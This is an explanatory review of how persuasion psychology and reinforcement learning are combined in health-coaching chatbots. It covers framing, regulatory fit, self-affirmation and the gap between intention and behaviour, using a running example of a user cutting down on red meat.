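# Using the psychology of persuasion to guide dialogue management in conversational agents: how it works and what it risks

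## What does a persuasive chatbot have to decide?

A persuasive conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people, in text or speech, to change their attitudes or habits. Researchers have built such agents to get people to eat less meat, exercise more or prepare to quit smoking. The work combines the psychology of persuasion, which studies when and why messages change people's minds, with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward over time. Researchers use both for dialogue management, which is the choice of what the program does next at each point in a conversation.

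Suppose Anna tells a coaching app that she has thought about eating less red meat, but that her family expects it on the table. The app could ask how confident she feels about cooking two meatless dinners a week. It could tell her that eating less red meat would be good for her heart, or warn her that her current diet raises her risk of bowel cancer. Or it could leave her alone until tomorrow. The question would yield information about Anna but give her no reason to change. Leaving her alone would avoid annoying her, though it would also achieve nothing tonight. The benefit or the warning might persuade her or put her off, and so far the app has very little information for choosing between them.

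### The parts of the agent

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard design as a loop. A language-understanding component turns the user's words into an abstract record of their meaning. The dialogue manager updates its summary of the conversation and picks an action. A language-generation component puts that action into words. In Anna's case, the first component might reduce her sentence to "interested; family objects", the dialogue manager might pick "ask about confidence", and the last component would write the question. For a long time, engineers designed the dialogue manager by hand as a flow chart, which was expensive to build and broke easily. Reinforcement learning replaces the flow chart with a rule the program learns.

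The **state** is everything about the situation that is relevant to choosing what to do next. In the example, that is how much Anna likes the idea of eating less meat, how confident she is that she can do it, and what the app has already sent her. An **action** is something the dialogue manager can do, and the example has four. The **reward** is a number the dialogue manager receives after an action. Here it could be the rise, on a seven-point scale, in Anna's answer to a question about whether she plans to cut down. A **policy** assigns an action to every state. One part of a policy might be "If she likes the idea but doubts she can do it, ask about the obstacles." Learning means searching for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole conversation, which is often not the one that gives the highest reward at the next step.

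A **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a one-point rise in intention counts as 1 if it happens now and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, if it happens three steps later. Asking three questions before sending the message is then worthwhile only if the answers lead to a message that works at least 37 per cent better than an uninformed guess. At a factor of 0, the agent would never ask anything. At 1, delay would not reduce the reward, so the agent could keep asking until Anna closed the app.

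*Applying Psychology of Persuasion to Conversational Agents through Reinforcement Learning* (Di Massimo, Carfora and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent designed to encourage healthier eating. The agent has twenty possible actions: it can ask one of sixteen questionnaire items or send one of four messages, which present the consequences of diet as gains, non-gains, losses or non-losses. The reward comes from the change in the user's intention to eat healthily, and the discount factor favours fast solutions. The agent has no option to say nothing. Training can't add an option that the designer left out, so the designer has already made part of the decision by writing the list of actions.

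### The user's mind as a hidden state

The app sees only what Anna types, so it cannot directly observe her confidence or how much she really likes the idea. Psychologists treat such things as latent variables, which questionnaires can only estimate. They also change over time. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which about half of the variation in people's intentions to exercise was within the same person over time rather than between people, and another that put the share at 71 per cent. A questionnaire that Anna filled in on Monday may therefore not describe her well on Thursday.

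The usual model for step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent knows the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent doesn't know the state. It gets an observation instead, such as an answer on a seven-point scale, that is only loosely related to the state. The agent therefore keeps a **belief state**, a list of the possible states with a probability for each.

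Suppose the app starts with even odds on whether Anna's confidence is low or high, and that people with low confidence answer "not very" to the confidence question three times as often as people with high confidence. If Anna answers "not very", the odds become three to one, and the probability of low confidence rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The policy then bases the app's next action on these probabilities. Another question may still be worth the delay at 75 per cent, but it probably isn't at 97 per cent.

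Engineers first adopted POMDPs to handle speech recognition errors. Young and colleagues report that recognisers of the time got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in places like cars and public spaces. The hidden state was mostly what the caller had said and wanted. A caller who wanted a hotel and got a list of bars would say so, and the system would update its probabilities. Persuasion is harder for a POMDP because the app has to estimate Anna's confidence, and she has no occasion to correct an estimate she never sees.

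### What the agent tries to change

Which hidden quantities belong in the state? Many health researchers would start from the theory of planned behaviour, which Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, set out, and which by April 2020 had figured in more than 4,200 papers, according to Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*. It has four main parts:

- *Attitude* is how favourably a person evaluates the behaviour.
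- *Subjective norm* is the social pressure the person perceives to do it or not to do it.
- *Perceived behavioural control* is how easy or difficult the person expects it to be. Bosnjak and colleagues use "self-efficacy" as an alternative name.
- *Intention* is how hard the person is willing to try.

Attitude, social pressure and perceived control shape intention, and intention leads to behaviour if the person actually has the means and opportunity. Perceived control also affects how strongly attitude and social pressure influence intention. If the theory is right, another fact about heart disease will do little to help someone who already likes the idea of eating less meat but sees no way to cook for a family that doesn't like it.

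"Attitude" also covers two different things. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) separate instrumental attitudes (is it healthy, is it worthwhile?) from experiential ones (is it pleasant?). They cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which only experiential attitudes still predicted behaviour after the researchers accounted for what people were already doing. The link was modest, with a partial correlation of 0.13. Whether Anna enjoys lentils may matter more than whether she thinks they are good for her, so an agent that relies on health facts may be addressing the less influential attitude.

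Di Massimo and colleagues' agent tracks attitude and self-efficacy, and its reward is based on intention. It has no variable for subjective norm, so it would have no way to record Anna's remark about her family, arguably the most useful thing she typed.

### Two routes to a changed attitude

The theory of planned behaviour identifies the quantities a message should change. To explain how a message changes them, designers often turn to the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" means careful thinking about the issue. On the *central route*, a person works through the arguments and judges them on their merits. On the *peripheral route*, a simple cue, such as an attractive source, persuades the person without their weighing the arguments. Which route dominates depends on motivation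 (whether the topic matters to the person) and ability (whether they have the knowledge and freedom from distraction to think about it). The amount of thinking varies by degrees, so most real cases fall between the two routes.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) illustrates the difference with a 1984 experiment. Students read about a proposal to raise tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one. They read three strong arguments for it, three weak ones, or all six. Students whose own university was involved judged the arguments by their quality, while those with nothing at stake went by the number of arguments and took more to be better.

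An app could exploit this. If Anna is distracted by cooking while she reads, six mediocre reasons might raise her stated intention more than three good ones. But Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitude change by the central route lasts longer, resists counter-arguments better and predicts behaviour better. An agent that measures intention a minute after the message can't distinguish the two kinds of change, so training will favour whichever produces the higher immediate score.

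Conversation may encourage the more thoughtful kind. In an experiment by Kim and Wang (2025), people who used ChatGPT thought harder about mental health information than people who used non-conversational online resources, apparently because the replies seemed to depend on what they had written. They also had greater self-efficacy afterward, though that doesn't necessarily lead to a change in behavior.

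### How much of an intention reaches behaviour

Intention is a convenient reward because a questionnaire can measure it in minutes, whereas a change of diet takes weeks to show. But a change in intention leads to a smaller change in behaviour.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) provides the standard evidence, pooling 47 randomised experiments that strengthened one group's intentions. Conner and Norman give the results in standard deviations, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Relative to the comparison group, intentions rose by 0.66 and behaviour changed by 0.36. In another 15 experiments, which hardly changed intentions (0.07), behaviour still changed by 0.20, so some of the 0.36 probably did not come from stronger intentions. For physical activity, behaviour changed even less relative to intentions.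 Across 11 experiments, intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15.

Intention has some value as a target, since the experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (the correlation was 0.57), but people often fail to act on their intentions. Instead of comparing averages, other researchers measure the share of people who intend to act but don't. For physical activity, Jekauc and colleagues cite a figure of 46 per cent. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a figure of 47.6 per cent from a newer meta-analysis.

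In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly, those who later reported doing so had made firmer plans and had stronger habits, as well as stronger intentions to begin with. For Anna, a firmer plan would mean deciding which two evenings and what to cook. An agent rewarded for the change in her intention gets no extra reward for helping her plan unless planning also raises her score on the questionnaire.

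### Why designers import theory

An agent could in principle learn all of this, including what persuades whom, from enough recorded conversations between coaches and clients. Di Massimo and colleagues object that the data would be very costly to collect, and that the approach relies on an even stronger assumption, that the program would discover the relevant psychology unaided.

Young and colleagues note that too few real users are often willing to help train a dialogue system, and their examples include tasks as simple as giving tourist information. Data on persuasion is even harder to collect, because someone who has read a warning can't then respond to a message about benefits as if they hadn't seen the warning. The number of possible attitude profiles also grows quickly. Eight questions with seven possible answers each allow 5,764,801 different sets of answers, far more than the 442 participants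 in the study behind the healthy-eating agent could cover.

The traits that matter also don't show in the text. A transcript of Anna's evening would contain her sentence about the family dinner but no measure of her self-efficacy. Anna is looking for a recipe, but someone else could type the same sentence while looking for an excuse. Large language models have since made fluent conversation easy to produce, but text alone still doesn't record what people intended before and after they talked.

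Theory gives the designer a few quantities and the presumed links between them. Researchers can estimate the strength of those links from a questionnaire study, then train the policy before any user interacts with it. Carfora, Di Massimo and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue management in conversational agents through psychology of persuasion and machine learning*, went on to study how to derive complete interaction policies this way.

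The case for doing so is plausible, but in 2019 it was only an argument, because Di Massimo and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained on transcripts. There is decent evidence that programmes based on the theory of planned behaviour can work. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 123 such programmes, found an average effect of 0.50 on behaviour. But this does not show that a dialogue policy built on the theory works better than one learned from data.

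The theory also implies that Anna's confidence matters without giving the app a rule for whether to ask about it now, after saying something about her heart, or not until tomorrow. Maalouly and Rossi (2026), in *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, complain that designers still lack integrated guidance for turning psychological constructs into particular dialogue choices. In systems that combine the two fields, reinforcement learning has to make those choices.

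## Does matching the wording to the person make a message more persuasive?

Di Massimo and colleagues' healthy-eating agent chooses among four messages that make roughly the same claim in different words. Psychologists call such wordings **frames**. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, define them by two choices: whether the message describes following the advice or ignoring it, and whether it mentions a pleasant outcome or an unpleasant one. A claim about red meat and the heart could reach Anna in any of these forms:

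| | Pleasant outcome | Unpleasant outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Following the advice** | *Gain:* "If you eat little red meat, you will have a healthy heart." | *Non-loss:* "If you eat little red meat, you will avoid heart disease." |
| **Not following the advice** | *Non-gain:* "If you eat a lot of red meat, you will miss out on a healthy heart." | *Loss:* "If you eat a lot of red meat, you will get heart disease." |

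Most health research compares only "gain-framed" messages, which can be anything in the top row, with "loss-framed" messages, which can be anything in the bottom row.

### Are the four wordings equivalent?

Taken literally, the four sentences make different claims, although researchers usually describe framing as changing the presentation and not the content. The gain message implies that eating little red meat is enough for a healthy heart, but leaves open whether people who keep eating steak can have one too. The non-gain message implies that they can't. Anna could believe either one and reject the other. The four agree only if she reads them loosely, as most readers probably do, to mean that people who eat less red meat are more likely to have a healthy heart than people who eat more.

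Published examples often differ in more than their frame. In *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gain frame by saying that exercise helps people lose weight, and the loss frame by saying that inactivity makes them gain it. Someone whose weight is steady without exercise could believe the first claim and know that the second is false. *A theory-based and data-driven approach*, a study of messages about exercise, gives one example for each of four frames, and these mention general health, blood pressure, circulation and lung capacity respectively. Two of them are also about sitting for too long, not about exercise. If the lung message did best in a trial, nobody could tell whether the loss frame or the mention of lungs had made the difference. A designer would need to know which it was to reuse the result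 in messages about red meat, though not to build an agent that only picks among these four messages.

### Promotion and prevention

Higgins's regulatory focus theory, published in 1997, offers an explanation for why one person responds to a gain and another to a loss. It distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. People with a **promotion focus** think about hopes and advancement, while people with a **prevention focus** think about duties and safety. According to *Framing Political Messages to Fit the Audience's Regulatory Orientation*, promotion-focused people are sensitive to whether good things happen (gains and non-gains), and prevention-focused people to whether bad things happen (losses and non-losses). In the table, promotion goes with the left-hand column and prevention with the right.

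According to the theory, promotion-focused people also prefer to pursue goals eagerly, and prevention-focused people prefer to pursue them vigilantly. *Regulatory fit* occurs when the manner of pursuit suits the focus. In 2004, Cesario, Grant and Higgins applied this idea to persuasion, proposing that a message that fits "feels right" and that this feeling carries over to the issue, making it seem more important. The healthy-heart messages should feel right to Anna if she hopes to have more energy, and the disease messages should feel right if she is worried because her father had a heart attack. Covey (2014) mentions in *The Role of Dispositional Factors in Moderating Message Framing Effects* that people may just pay more attention to the kind of outcome they already care about, a simpler mechanism that could operate alongside regulatory fit.

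Fit doesn't always help the persuader. *Eye-tracking evidence shows that non-fit messaging impacts attention, attitudes and choice* describes fit as strengthening people's confidence in their initial attitude, and poor fit as weakening that attitude. If Anna already disliked the idea of meatless dinners, a well-fitted message could make her more certain of her dislike.

A rival theory, reinforcement sensitivity theory, groups the messages by the table's rows instead of its columns. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues summarise it as positing one brain system that responds to rewards and to escaping punishment (gains and non-losses), and another that responds to punishment and to missing a reward (losses and non-gains). The two theories agree on where gain and loss messages belong but disagree about non-gain and non-loss messages. Suppose Anna is hopeful and responsive to rewards. "You will miss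 out on a healthy heart" suits her according to Higgins, but not according to the rival theory. Experiments that use only plain gain and loss messages can't show which theory is right, so a designer who wants to use all four frames has conflicting guidance.

Regulatory focus can also change with the situation. *Promoting physical activity* distinguishes a lasting focus, which comes from upbringing and past successes and failures, from a temporary one caused by the current task. Anna may be hopeful by temperament and still feel anxious on the evening after a blood test. An agent that relied on last month's measurement of her focus would then choose its wording from the wrong column.

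### Neither gain nor loss wins overall

The best-known prediction about framing in health depends on the behavior being encouraged, not on personality. Rothman and Salovey argued in the 1990s that people accept more risk when they are thinking about losses. Loss frames should therefore work better for screening, which feels risky because it may reveal a disease, and gain frames should work better for eating well and exercising, which feel safe.

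The evidence that matching the wording to the person makes a message more persuasive is modest at best. Many of the reviews report a correlation, *r*, between the frame and the outcome. If half of all readers take the advice, an *r* of 0.10 means that about 55 per cent do so with the better wording and 45 per cent with the worse one. *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2011) pooled 94 studies and found gain frames more persuasive than loss frames for preventive behaviour, with an *r* of 0.083, or about 54 per cent against 46. It found no difference for screening. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) found loss frames more persuasive for screening, but with an *r* of only 0.04, across 53 studies and 9,145 people.

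Gallagher and Updegraff found that gain-framed messages had an advantage in changing people's behavior, but they found no effect of framing on attitudes or intentions. If that is right, an agent rewarded for changes in intention can't learn the one general advantage that their analysis detected.

Later work on exercise is even less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues pooled ten trials with 1,355 inactive adults. Gain frames had an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour, but both results were compatible with no difference. The advantage for behaviour was larger among adults under 60, at 0.38, but the reviewers rated the overall evidence on behaviour as low certainty. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found no significant difference in 32 comparisons with 11,814 people, although gain frames should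 work better for vaccination because it is preventive. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, a review of 19 studies, also found no clear effect.

An average effect near zero could mean that framing does nothing, or that it affects people differently. If gain frames work better for half of Anna's neighbours and loss frames work better by the same amount for the other half, a trial that averages over the whole street will show no difference.

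Covey's review favours the second explanation. It covers 50 experiments that tested whether the effect of a gain or loss frame depends on who reads it. Only 16 of 81 tests found that one frame beat the other overall, but 47 of 100 found that the better frame depended on some characteristic of the reader. Chance alone would produce about five. The pattern is plausible for several traits:

- People who enjoy thinking hard tended to respond more to loss frames, perhaps because bad news weighs more when a reader examines it closely. Readers who skim may go by the pleasant tone of a gain frame.
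- In three studies, people with mixed feelings about exercise, low-fat food or condoms responded more to losses, and people with settled feelings responded more to gains.
- Three studies found loss frames most persuasive among people with high self-efficacy, who may feel able to do something about the threat. Four other experiments on self-efficacy and similar kinds of confidence found no such pattern.

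Emotion may also help make gain and loss frames about equally persuasive. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that gain frames raise positive emotions by 0.31 standard deviations and loss frames raise negative ones by 0.22. The emotions each frame raises then make that frame more effective.

### How much does matching add?

If the better frame depends on the reader, an agent that has information about the reader should be more persuasive than one that doesn't. For regulatory focus and the related tendencies to seek rewards or avoid punishments, six of the ten experiments in Covey's review found that matching frames worked better. Three of those six were about flossing. Covey couldn't calculate an average effect because some researchers had left out the necessary figures, and most of those researchers didn't supply them when asked.

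Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis gives an average effect, though for a much broader class of messages. It pools 702 experiments with 206,482 participants in which researchers matched messages to people's goals, values or other motives. Matched messages were more persuasive than the alternatives, with an average effect of *r* = 0.20, or about 0.40 standard deviations. This is a respectable effect for a change of message, since matching to demographic traits or health beliefs usually yields an *r* below 0.10.

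The average effect was smaller, at 0.15, when experimenters matched frames to traits people already had, which is the case most relevant to Anna's app. It was 0.22 when they first put people into a hopeful or cautious frame of mind, or matched the message to the product. Effects were also smaller in health than in consumer research, fell below 0.10 among patients and people at risk of a disease, and faded with time. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments used students.

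Di Massimo and colleagues' agent tracks attitude and self-efficacy, which are beliefs about the behaviour rather than motives. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that nobody had adequately reviewed the matching of frames to personal beliefs, so the average of 0.15 may not apply to this kind of agent.

The effect of matching also varies widely between studies, which an average doesn't show. A *prediction interval* gives the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. For most of the outcomes in the 2022 meta-analysis, it ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50, so the next attempt at matching could make a message much more persuasive or clearly less persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found the same problem in 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing messages, such as whether to tell a story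 or mention the other side's arguments. The typical advantage of the better option was about 0.10, and the prediction intervals included both positive and negative values even when the analysis specified the conditions under which an option should work. They stress that these results concern differences between messages, so two messages can both be persuasive even if one is hardly more persuasive than the other.

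### The cost of a wrong guess

Most matching experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one and find the matched one more persuasive. This comparison can't show whether matching helps, mismatching hurts, or both. To tell these apart, a study also needs a neutral message that neither appeals to the reader's motives nor conflicts with them.

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, ran two experiments with such a message. In the first, 689 American adults rated how much six motives for volunteering, such as advancing a career, learning something or pleasing friends, mattered to them. Each then read one of seven descriptions of a volunteer post at a recycling plant. All seven mentioned drawbacks. In six, the drawbacks threatened one of the motives. In the description that threatened the learning motive, for example, the supervisor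 might give inaccurate information about the work. The seventh had general drawbacks, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour.

Readers' intention to volunteer averaged 4.90 on a seven-point scale after the neutral description, 4.01 when the drawbacks threatened one of their less important motives, and 3.54 when the drawbacks threatened an important one. These are drops of 0.51 and 0.78 standard deviations from the neutral average. Both threatening versions also made people angrier and more frustrated.

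This shows that a message is less persuasive when it conflicts with a person's motives, especially a motive that matters more to them. It is weak evidence about wording, because the descriptions contained different bad news, whereas Anna's four messages are supposed to contain the same news. Someone who volunteers to learn, for example, has a good reason to avoid a supervisor who gets the facts wrong.

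The second experiment also included matched messages, and the researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance. They showed 1,101 American adults, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, one of three adverts for an invented charity that aimed to cut crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal advert offered services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one promoted neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one proposed meetings with community leaders. The liberal and conservative adverts also described their goals in openly political terms.

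Moderate liberals, who scored 2 on the seven-point political scale, rated the charity 0.07 standard deviations higher after the liberal advert than after the neutral one, and 1.05 lower after the conservative advert than after the neutral one. The mismatched advert therefore lowered their ratings by fifteen times as much as the matched advert raised them. A matched advert clearly beat both others only among people near the ends of the scale. Over most of the range, the neutral advert did best or was statistically indistinguishable from the matched one. Without the neutral advert, the experiment would have appeared to show that matching works. Mismatched adverts also made people more willing to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

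Some of this imbalance may come from the adverts themselves rather than the mismatch. The published coefficients imply that people in the middle of the political scale, who favoured neither side, still rated the charity 0.50 standard deviations lower after the conservative advert than after the neutral one, and 0.26 lower after the liberal advert. The adverts' open partisanship, which is absent from a sentence about hearts, may have put people off generally. That would reduce the benefit of a match and increase the harm of a mismatch.

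Health frames may also do less harm because the motives they appeal to can coexist. Liberal and conservative views often contradict each other, but Anna can hope for more energy and also want to avoid a heart attack. A disease warning may miss her main motive without opposing it, and would then act more like a neutral message than a mismatched one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues caution that they designed both experiments to provoke conflict, and that the balance of benefit and harm probably differs elsewhere.

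### When is a neutral message the better bet?

The answer depends on how often the agent guesses correctly. Choosing a frame beats staying neutral, on average, when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *p* is the probability of a correct guess, *b* is the benefit of a matched message over a neutral one, and *h* is the harm of a mismatched one. So *p* must exceed *h* / (*b* + *h*). The agent needs to be right more than half the time if the harm equals the benefit, and more than three-quarters of the time if the harm is three times the benefit.

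The published results allow a rough estimate of that threshold. In the 2022 meta-analysis, matched messages were more persuasive than generic ones, which are the same for everyone, by an *r* of 0.17, and more persuasive than messages that conflicted with people's motives by an *r* of 0.30. Converted to standard deviations, this suggests that a matched message does about 0.35 better than a generic one and a conflicting message about 0.28 worse. The figures for the political experiment come from its regression coefficients for attitudes to the charity.

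| Setting | Benefit of a right guess | Harm of a wrong guess | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of matching studies | 0.35 | 0.28 | about 45% |
| Strong conservatives | 0.35 | 0.76 | about 70% |
| Strong liberals | 0.23 | 1.33 | about 85% |
| Moderate conservatives | 0.07 | 0.60 | about 90% |
| Moderate liberals | 0.07 | 1.05 | about 95% |

The top row is an indirect estimate because it comes from subtracting the results of different sets of studies, few of which were about diet. If the app estimates a 75 per cent probability that Anna has a promotion focus, then on the average figures it should send her a gain message. If health frames worked like the political adverts, that probability would justify a gain message only for readers who reacted like the strong conservatives, and everyone else should get a neutral message.

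Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion, although earlier researchers had assumed that conservatives, for example, would respond to appeals to purity. Messages matched to a person's top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for policy. Messages based on the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An agent that knows little about its user may therefore do best to appeal to the most common motive, and should be wary of inferring motives from the group a person belongs to.

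The agent could also try to prompt the focus it needs instead of guessing the person's existing one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that a message can open with talk of growth or of safety, which puts the reader in that frame of mind, and then continue with wording that matches. Anna would then not need to fill in the questionnaire. However, most of the evidence for influencing people's focus comes from laboratories, and it is unclear how well this would work in a busy kitchen.

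Language models can now write messages to match a reader's personality, which is making variants easier to produce, but a poorly chosen variant does as much harm as before. The safeguard is to let the agent decline to choose a frame. It could state the dietary recommendation without mentioning any consequences, or mention a pleasant and an unpleasant outcome together. Neither option is among the twenty actions of Di Massimo and colleagues' agent. When its probabilities are close to even, it can ask Anna another question or pick one of the four frames anyway.

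## Can affirming people's values make them more open to health advice?

A message in the right frame can still fail because Anna doesn't want it to be true. If red meat is bad for the heart, she has been harming herself and her family at dinner for years. She would be more comfortable concluding that the researchers exaggerate.

Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele set out in 1988, explains this as self-protection. People want to see themselves as competent and morally adequate, which Steele called *self-integrity*. A health warning threatens that view because it implies that they are choosing to do something harmful or irrational (Seaman, Robinson and colleagues, 2021, *Association of Spontaneous and Induced Self-Affirmation With Smoking Cessation*). Common defences include blaming a failure on circumstances, deciding that the subject doesn't matter, and examining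 unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence (Sherman and Hartson, 2011). Defences like these let Anna protect her self-image without changing her diet.

The theory predicts that people will need these defences less if they have just reflected on something else they value about themselves. If Anna has been writing about her loyalty to her friends, she can take a warning about meat as a criticism only of what she eats and consider whether it is correct, even though she has learned nothing new about meat from the writing.

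### The exercise and its control

In *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, Good, Harris and colleagues (2014) used the standard exercise with 125 British teenagers. Half wrote about why their most important value mattered to them. The control group wrote about why their least important value might matter to someone else. Everyone then read the same message about exercise and heart disease.

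In one quicker version, the "kindness questionnaire", people answer ten yes-or-no questions to which almost everyone can say yes. In another, they rate how well a list of good qualities describes them.

The affirmed value should be unrelated to the health warning. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), which gives advice for voice assistants, explains that praising the threatened part of someone's identity can remind them how far they fall short of their ideal. Asking Anna to write about protecting her family's health, and then telling her that her cooking endangers it, could make her less open to the advice. The value must also be important to her. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* points out that mass advertising can hardly tailor affirmations to each viewer. A chatbot can tailor them by asking each user what they value.

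The experiment closest to Anna's situation is in *Effects of experimentally induced self-affirmation on the openness to meat reduction* (Branković, Budžak and colleagues, 2023). Participants wrote about a personal value, a value of their ethnic group or, in the control condition, a favourite colour. All then read an article about the health risks of meat. Those who had written about a value were more willing to reconsider how much meat they ate, although the effect depended on their self-esteem and on how often they ate meat. The researchers measured openness straight after the article and did not track what participants ate afterwards.

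### The average effect and the larger trials

*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis that first appeared online in 2014, pooled 144 tests. It gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intention to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
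| Behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

Affirmation's effect on behaviour is more than twice its effect on intention, whereas persuasion usually changes intentions more than behaviour. The rows come from different sets of tests, so the comparison is rough. If the difference is real, an agent rewarded for changes in intention would undervalue affirmation.

The figure for behaviour also comes from small studies, with an average of 59 participants per test. A study of that size has about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.32. If researchers published successful studies more readily than failed ones, the true effect is smaller than 0.32.

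Larger trials have been less encouraging. *A theory-based online health behaviour intervention for new university students (U@Uni)* (Epton, Norman and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which students were given a website, and later an app, that combined affirmation with health messages and planning. Six months into university, 8.7 per cent of that group smoked, compared with 13.0 per cent of the control group. Drinking, diet and exercise did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the students got all three components together, the trial can't show whether affirmation contributed anything.

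In *A randomized controlled trial of a brief online intervention*, Norman, Cameron and colleagues (2018) tested each component separately. They randomly assigned 2,951 incoming students to affirm their values or not, to see messages about binge drinking or not, and to make plans to avoid it or not. The messages reduced drinking over the first six months, but affirmation had no overall effect. Among students who had not affirmed their values, those who saw the messages binged 0.88 times a week, compared with 1.19 times for those who didn't. Students who had affirmed their values binged 1.11 times a week with or without the messages, so affirmation seems to have cancelled the messages' benefit. This is weak evidence of harm, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and many students had dropped out.

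Norman and colleagues suggest that the students had little to be defensive about, because the messages concerned drinking they had not yet done. They also cite a study in which students who affirmed a social value became keener to binge drink, presumably because they associated drinking with friendship. Anna's app could backfire in the same way, because the value she cares about most may well be her family, who expect meat on the table.

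### When open-minded people say no

Affirmation is supposed to make people judge a message on its merits, so it should make a weak message less persuasive. Good and colleagues review several experiments in which this happened. In one, people read about a link between caffeine and a breast disease. When the evidence cited was less reliable, those who had affirmed a value felt less at risk and less inclined to cut down on caffeine than the control group did. In another, affirmation made people more negative about a weak message on the benefits of quitting smoking.

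In their own experiment, Good and colleagues told teenagers to exercise for at least an hour every day, a demanding recommendation that almost none of them already met. Affirming the teenagers' values made the less active ones more receptive to the message, but made it less acceptable to those who already exercised for an hour on more than about three days a week. These more active teenagers had reason to doubt that they were endangering their hearts, and those who were affirmed seem to have recognized this.

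The same would apply to Anna if she ate one steak every two weeks and the app told her to give it up. An agent that relies on weak arguments shouldn't affirm her values first.

Affirmation can also fail when the message is sound. *Understanding self-affirmation effects* (2021) reports an experiment in which 422 people read about the risks of heavy drinking. Some wrote a values essay or rated their own good qualities, and others did an unrelated task or none. Affirmation reduced discomfort and increased acceptance of the message among people with relatively high self-esteem, but did the opposite among those with relatively low self-esteem. The researchers conclude that affirmation draws on self-esteem as a resource, so someone who thinks poorly of herself may struggle to write about her strengths and feel worse for having tried. Few participants had very low self-esteem, so the effect on such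 people is unclear. Even so, a health app that uses affirmation may discourage some of the people who most need help.

### Who resists a warning?

An agent could offer the exercise only to users who are likely to be defensive. He, Calluso and colleagues (2025), in *Self-image matters*, looked for such people in three online experiments with 200, 201 and 300 participants. Each participant read either gain-framed messages about healthy eating or loss-framed ones, such as a warning that unhealthy eating may shorten your life. The researchers measured *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose.

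Loss frames produced significantly more reactance overall in only one of the three experiments. But in the first two, they did so among participants with a weaker promotion focus (40 and 49 per cent of the samples), and in the third, among the 48 per cent who cared most about how others saw them. People who felt more reactance liked the messages less and were less willing to receive more of them, which matters for an app that Anna can delete.

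He and colleagues explain these results with Steele's theory: someone who readily imagines a healthy future self can fall back on that image when a warning suggests an unhealthy future. This is plausible, but nobody in these experiments did an affirmation exercise, so the results can't show that doing one would have reduced the reactance. Ferrer, Cerully and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence. *Greater benefit of self-affirmation for prevention-focused individuals prior to threatening health messages* found that affirmation before such messages helped prevention-focused people more. An agent that estimates regulatory focus to choose a frame might therefore use the same estimate to decide whether to affirm the user's values first.

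### Affirmation in software

Taber, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *A Pilot Test of Self-Affirmations to Promote Smoking Cessation*, added affirmations to a text-message service for people trying to quit. For one group, they replaced about a fifth of the usual motivational texts with ones asking smokers to recall, for example, a time they had made someone laugh. Six weeks after their quit date, 39 of the 650 smokers who got affirmations and 32 of the 611 who didn't reported having quit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 81 people who answered the final question, the affirmed group did better: 39 of 40 had quit, compared with 32 of 41 in the other group. But people who have relapsed may not reply, so this comparison could be misleading. The service also offered some users a five-question affirmation exercise before they quit, but only 17 eligible users finished it.

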